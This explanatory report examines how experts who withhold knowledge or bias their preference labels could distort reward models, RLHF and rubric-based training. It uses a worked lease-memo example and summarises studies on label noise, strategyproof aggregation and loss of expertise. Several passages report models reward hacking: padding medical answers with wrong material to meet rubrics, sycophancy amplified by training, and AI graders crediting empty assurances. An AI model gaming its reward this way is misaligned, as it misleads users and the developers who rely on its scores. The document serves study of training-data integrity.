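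Withholding is the hardest to catch because a lawyer who leaves out something she knows can still write an accurate memo in her own words and take the expected two hours. A buyer that knows about guarantees can add a compulsory question on whether the tenant signed one, which she must answer or visibly leave blank. But the buyer can only add that question if it knows to ask, and it hired the lawyer partly because it lacked that knowledge.

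Krishnaswamy and colleagues also look for decision rules under which revealing more information can never count against an applicant. A data contract could copy this by paying a lawyer for each valid criterion and never cutting her pay for one the reviewer rejects. That would help with lawyers who keep quiet to avoid arguing with a reviewer. It wouldn't persuade a lawyer who keeps quiet to protect her future income, unless the payment exceeded what she expected to lose. It could also lead lawyers to submit many criteria that add little.

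The method biologists use to count fish can also estimate how many criteria are missing without identifying them. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose one lawyer lists 20 criteria for the lease problem and another, working separately, lists 15, of which 12 are also on the first list. The second lawyer found 12 of the first lawyer's 20, or 60 percent. If she was equally likely to find any valid criterion, her 15 are about 60 percent of the total, so the total is about 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are probably still missing.

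This gives the buyer a reason to hire a third lawyer, but the estimate is reliable only if what one lawyer misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If both leave out guarantees, even for different reasons, the estimate is too low and the buyer may stop looking.

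## What self-interested experts do to reward models and human feedback

The harm from faulty expert data that gets past a buyer's checks depends heavily on whether the errors all push the model in the same direction. Researchers have studied this mostly by planting errors themselves. No published study seems to have traced how something a real expert withheld affected a finished model, so the harm from experts who protect their jobs is still inferred from those experiments.

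### From a biased choice to a biased model

Reward models usually turn experts' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has a score of a and answer B a score of b, the chance that an expert prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the experts' choices as closely as possible.

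Suppose memo A warns the shop owner about her personal guarantee of the rent, while memo B reads better but omits the guarantee. Among honest property lawyers, 60 percent prefer A. If tired lawyers click the wrong button on a random 20 percent of comparisons, A loses a fifth of its votes, gains a fifth of B's, and still wins with 56 percent. If instead 20 percent of the lawyers always choose B to keep models from learning about guarantees, A gets only 48 percent and B wins.

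The next stage, training the model on these scores, magnifies the difference. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of it that multiplies the odds that the model writes A instead of B by e^(β(a − b)), where β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. The table assumes that β is 10 and that the model wrote both memos equally often before this training.

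| Feedback | Lawyers' choices for A | Score of A minus score of B | Trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| Random errors on 20 percent | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 20 percent always choose B | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

More data reduces the effect of random errors. B has about an 11 percent chance of winning by luck in 100 comparisons, but less than a one in 10,000 chance in 1,000. With the shared bias, more data makes the reward model more likely to rank B above A, which is the wrong order. A's chance of winning falls from about 34 percent in 100 comparisons to 10 percent in 1,000 and close to zero in 10,000.

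If a share p of honest experts prefers A, the order reverses once the share of all experts who always choose B exceeds 1 − 0.5/p. That threshold is 17 percent in this example, 44 percent if nine in ten honest experts prefer A, and 4 percent if they split 52 to 48.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply similar arithmetic to raters under stress. They propose a hypothesis and do not measure an effect, but the calculation works for any shared motive. It also shows that a large workforce can provide little independent evidence. If raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

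There is experimental evidence that training magnifies a bias in a reward model, though the bias studied was flattery. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had publicly available reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, agreeing earned the higher average score. They then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the questions where the reward model favoured it and reduced agreement on the others.

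Nobody suggests that the people behind those reward models were protecting their jobs, and some of the tilt may come from the reward models' own errors. The effect also has mathematical limits. A model that already mentions guarantees almost every time will barely change. A few near-unanimous comparisons can also outweigh many mildly biased ones. For example, if 60 percent choose B in nine comparisons and 99 percent choose A in a tenth, A gets the higher average score.

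### How reward models cope with wrong labels

Reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with random ones. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80 percent when a quarter of the labels were random, 76 percent when half were, and 53 percent, little better than guessing, when all were. A random label is sometimes right by luck, so fewer than a quarter of the labels were wrong in the first case.

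Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of a public dataset, then trained reward models of two sizes on it. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between better and worse answers, and swapping 33 percent halved the larger model's. Developers might not notice, because they usually check how often the reward model picks the better answer. That figure fell by less than one percentage point when 10 percent of the labels were swapped.

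The effect of the errors depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of labels with the clearest answers, most of the reward signal survived, but swapping the 30 percent that were the closest calls nearly destroyed it. An expert who wanted to mislead would probably choose close calls too, because a reviewer couldn't easily say she was wrong. That strategy is a guess, although Wu did measure the damage from such errors.

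Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, even though the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of answers increased. Wu judged quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment measures departure from those labels, which may also have been flawed.

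Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose wrong labels. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. On some trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to object in 91 percent of these cases, and some wrote reasons that fitted the rejected answer.

#### Corrections after the fact

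If a developer knows that a share ε of labels is wrong at random, it can work backwards to the true share of preferences:

true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method built on the same idea. If the observed figure is 56 percent and the error rate is 20 percent, the formula recovers the honest figure of 60 percent. At an error rate of 50 percent, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information.

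The correction makes the estimate worse when lawyers share a bias. If 20 percent of them always choose B and the developer assumes the errors are random, the correction changes the observed 48 percent to 47 percent, slightly further from the true 60 percent. To recover the true figure, the developer would have to know how many lawyers were biased and in which direction.

Other methods look for individual labels that seem wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested one such method in simulations. It corrected between 27 and 85 percent of planted errors, doing best when the right answer was most obvious, and almost every label it changed had been wrong. The paper concludes that no method can correct errors in close comparisons.

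A developer can also rely more on raters who seem dependable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from estimating each rater's reliability. But if most lawyers hide the same point, the honest one looks unreliable. The choice of whom to trust can also change what the model learns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from a dataset about harmful requests flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

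Security researchers have shown that people who deliberately corrupt training data can change how a model behaves, so suppliers of data have some power over the result. However, an attacker teaches the model something specific, while a self-interested expert may only want to keep it from learning something.

### Demonstrations with a step left out

The clearest measurement of how much omissions harm a model comes from school mathematics. *Mind the Gap* (2025) deleted steps at random from worked solutions, always keeping the final step, and trained a small language model on the rest. The table shows how many new problems the model then solved.

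| Steps removed from each solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| One | 63% |
| Two | 60% |
| Three | 40% |
| All but the last | 14% |

These figures come from the end of a short training run and varied before that. In the second half, the result for three missing steps ranged from 27 to 48 percent, but the pattern is still clear. Every solution in the training data ended with its original answer, so a reviewer who looked only at the answers would have found nothing wrong.

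The researchers noted that human experts often skip steps that seem trivial to them, without meaning to hide anything. They trained a second model to find and fill the gaps. Filling the gaps in a large collection of solutions from examinations, competitions and online forums raised another model's average test score from 44 to 50 percent. This works because the missing steps can be filled in with ordinary mathematical knowledge. It would be much harder to fill in a step that only a few lawyers know, and an expert who hid a step on purpose would choose one of those over a trivial one.

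Demonstrations can also contain too few mistakes to learn from, as they did for driving models that copied good drivers. *HITCH* (2026) describes the same weakness in a humanoid robot's control model that learned from nearly faultless teachers. When the model misjudged an object's position, it calculated its next movements from the wrong position without checking it. The researchers suggest adding demonstrations with mistakes and corrections, but had not yet tested this. A lawyer who submits a polished memo without her abandoned drafts could leave a similar gap in the training data, even if she has no wish to hide anything.

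### Rubrics that omit a criterion

Unlike a false preference, a missing criterion leaves the model's reward the same whether or not it warns about guarantees. Training may still discourage the warning if it displaces content that could earn points.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when rubrics leave important things out. They trained a small language model on medical questions, using a strong AI grader to apply the rubrics. Three leading models then compared its answers with those it had given before training. These models preferred the new answers on 86 percent of questions when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the old answers on 78 percent when they were not.

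The model had learned to add more material, some of it wrong. On a seven-point scale, its new answers were about one point more complete but nearly one point less accurate and three points less concise. Around 90 percent of the rubric points were for including something, while less than 9 percent depended on whether statements were true or the answer avoided unwanted content.

The study demonstrated this decline, at least as measured by AI judges, whose verdicts on individual criteria matched those of medical experts about as well as experts match one another. It is less certain that the missing criteria caused the decline, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with fuller rubrics to see whether it went away. An automated system wrote the rubrics, so the gaps didn't come from anyone's self-interest.

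Even a criterion in the rubric can have little effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in an ordinary weighted total, an answer can make up for missing something critical by meeting easier criteria. Suppose the lease rubric has 20 points, five of them for the guarantee. A memo that omits the guarantee but meets every other criterion gets 15. One that covers the guarantee but misses three two-point items gets 14, so training favours the worse memo. A developer can avoid this by withholding the other points unless the answer meets the critical criterion.

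AI graders can also award the five points too easily. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes graders that gave high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content was missing. Such a grader might accept "review all your obligations carefully" as a warning about the guarantee.

One remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to ignore a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't settle on a template that satisfies the whole list. *RubricArmor* (2026) observes that such methods change the training but don't fix the defects in the rubric. It instead repairs rubrics before training starts, which requires a person or model that can identify what is missing.

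### Which faults a test in the world can expose

A developer can check code by running it, but the results of long-term medical or legal advice may take years to appear, and often nobody reports them to the developer.

| Fault in the data | Software | Long-term advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer the worse answer | Exposed if the worse program fails its tests | Often nobody learns which answer was worse |
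| A demonstration skips a step | Exposed if the program fails, and the model can practise until it succeeds | The advice can look complete without it |
| A rubric omits a criterion | Exposed if a test covers the missing requirement | The harm may appear years later or never |

The guarantee only matters if the shop closes, so a developer that surveyed its users a month after they got the memo would find them satisfied. Medical advice is even harder to check because most patients do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the advice. If an omission raised the ten-year risk of a stroke from 10 to 12 percent, a trial would need to follow about 3,800 patients in each group for ten years to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

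Automated tests don't fully protect software from biased feedback, because a programmer could withhold what she knows about keeping a system maintainable and the code would still pass. In law and medicine, a computer can check some answers, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a dose exceeds the recommended limit. A task's exposure to biased feedback depends more on how soon and how clearly mistakes show up than on the profession.

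### Training rules that discourage misreporting

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters may start to act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers. Developers could combine experts' answers in a way that gives nobody a reason to lie. Most of the work on this problem is mathematical.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show how a rater can gain by misreporting her preferences. In an example adapted from theirs, one rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about clarity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and zero on clarity. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike clarity as much as she likes accuracy, A appears worthless to her, its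 total drops to 0.5, and B wins. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the other rater gets nothing. The researchers also prove that with more raters, one person's misreporting can in the worst case ruin the result for almost everyone.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Such rules exist, but with k raters, the most that any such rule can guarantee is 1/k of the best model's benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, which is that a strategyproof rule has to either follow one fixed person's wishes or choose between two fixed options. Either can turn out badly for everyone else. The 1/k limit describes the worst case, and a typical loss could be much smaller.

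Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median, the middle value when the answers are in order. Suppose we infer from five raters' choices how much each values a warning about guarantees. Four value it at 1, and the fifth, who wants it gone, exaggerates to −20. The average is −3.2, which would train the model to avoid the warning, but the median is still 1.

The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If three raters value a feature at 0 and two value it at 5, the average is 2 but the median is 0, so the model gives the feature no weight even though it matters a lot to two of them. The method also needs more data. Even when all k raters agree, its guaranteed limit on errors from small samples is k times looser than for a single rater. It removes most, but not all, of the incentive to lie, and only if training can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently.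 These are theorems, so they don't show how much accuracy a commercial model would lose.

Using the median offers little protection when members of a profession share an interest. If three of the five raters want the warning gone, so does the median rater. These rules are also designed to elicit raters' true preferences, while a developer hiring lawyers wants to know which memo is better. A lawyer who wants a less capable model could honestly report that preference.

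#### Paying for honesty

Payment is the main alternative to changing the rule. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) concludes that when a developer tries to maximise groups' combined benefit without payments, the groups can usually gain by misreporting. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that suitable charges can make truthful reporting each rater's best choice, whatever the others report.

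*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) sets payments so that a rater earns more by being honest than by lying, by a margin at least as large as what the rater would gain elsewhere from the lie. This margin can be smallest for people whose individual answers hardly matter. In the earlier example of an expert charging for lost income, it would be just over $50 for a worker with thousands of possible substitutes and over $150,000 for the only person who could supply a missing skill.

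Like peer prediction, these schemes mostly compare one person's answer with other people's, so they can't reveal a criterion that nobody wrote down.

### When models supply the feedback

Individual experts now have less direct influence over training than they did when people compared most answers by hand. Computers check much of the work in mathematics and programming, AI graders, which have no salary to protect, apply rubrics, and models write many of those rubrics. A few biased lawyers among thousands of raters are therefore unlikely to do much harm to a general-purpose model, especially on questions that textbooks answer.

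An early bias could still survive in a narrow field. Suppose lawyers write 50 lease rubrics, none of which mention guarantees. The developer has a model draft 5,000 more from these examples, and another model uses them to grade answers. To check the grader, the developer compares its scores with those of lawyers using the same rubrics and finds that they agree closely. The next model learns from the highest-scoring answers, few of which discuss guarantees. By then the original lawyers may have left, and nobody has checked how the advice worked out for any tenant.

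Developers and researchers already use each of these techniques, but the full sequence is an inference. Several things could interrupt it. The models were trained on court decisions and legal guides that discuss guarantees, so one of them might add the criterion unprompted. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, AI judges detected that answers had got worse once the judges stopped relying on the rubrics. Omissions of public knowledge may therefore be short-lived. Knowledge that exists only in experts' heads is more likely to stay missing, because neither the grader nor the next model can learn it elsewhere.

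AI feedback also has its own biases. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a systematically biased AI labeller. It always gives the same verdict on the same pair, but more of its verdicts are wrong as its bias increases, so a consistent labeller isn't necessarily accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect of a weak grader on the medical questions. The judges unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit early in training, and 65 percent by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

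Better graders thus removed most of one problem, but developers can't use them to check whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones. In fields where results can't be tested quickly in practice, people who know the work still have to judge that.

### The supply of competent judges

If AI reduces hiring in a profession, fewer people may learn enough to judge work in that field. *The Benchmark Ceiling*, which found in pay records that difficult tasks paid more, also formally models why such judges could become scarce. A test question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. Like a training rubric, a question stops being useful once models reliably answer it correctly, and only people near the top of their field can write replacements.

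*The Benchmark Ceiling* models the random noise in a test score as having a variance of σ²/B², where σ² is a constant and B measures how well the questions distinguish the best models. Halving B therefore quadruples the variance. The paper assumes that the cost of a valid question rises ever faster with difficulty. It also predicts that companies will spend too little on good tests, because regulators, customers and rivals share the benefits. The pay premium fits this account, but nobody has measured the rising cost or the underinvestment.

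*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models what happens to experts when AI improves by learning from records of their work. Workers become skilled by doing their jobs, so a worker who hands most tasks to AI gets more done today but learns less. Her records also do little to improve the AI, since they mostly repeat what it has already learned. The harm from the poorer data falls on others, so workers as a group use AI more than is good for them.

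In the model, skill changes from one year to the next according to

1 / (next year's skill) = ρ² / (skill + learning) + v

where ρ measures how far old knowledge still applies and v how much the field changes in a year. With invented values of 0.9 for ρ² and 0.02 for v, a worker who gains 5 units of learning a year settles at a skill of about 16. If AI does most of her work and she gains only 1 unit, she settles at about 9. In the full model, skilled people also learn more from each task, and this creates the trap. Workers who start above a certain level keep improving, while those who start below it rely on AI and never catch up.

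Cai set the model's values to match American-style careers and early patterns of AI use, then compared the market outcome with the best a planner could achieve. When all new workers start with little skill, AI ends up doing 88 percent of the work in the market and 39 percent under the planner. In the long run, the planner's outcome is worth about 12 percent more to workers over their lifetimes. But the transition is slow and brings losses, and including it shrinks the gain to 0.3 percent. Making AI twenty times better at processing data doesn't solve the problem, because by then people are producing hardly any new information for it to process.

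Evidence supports parts of this account. Cai cites studies in which AI use slowed software developers' learning and worsened the diagnoses of doctors who relied on it. Another study found that weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25 percent after ChatGPT appeared. The remaining steps, in which weaker skills lead to poorer training data and then to worse AI, are still predictions for most professions. Cai expects the effect to be weaker where outcomes are easy to verify, because those outcomes can keep improving the data no matter who did the work.

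Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar reach a related conclusion in a model summarised by MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). In their model, accurate AI advice gives people less reason to study. Shared knowledge then shrinks because it depends on what individuals learn, and it can disappear if it falls below a critical level. Compulsory professional training slows the loss. Medicine, where doctors must train for years whatever AI can do, should therefore keep more competent judges than fields where people learn mainly through junior jobs that employers can cut.

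A smaller pool of judges would also make each one's motives matter more. In the memo example, the order reverses once more than a sixth of experts always choose B. That would take 17 biased lawyers if 100 were available to judge commercial leases, but only one if five were available.
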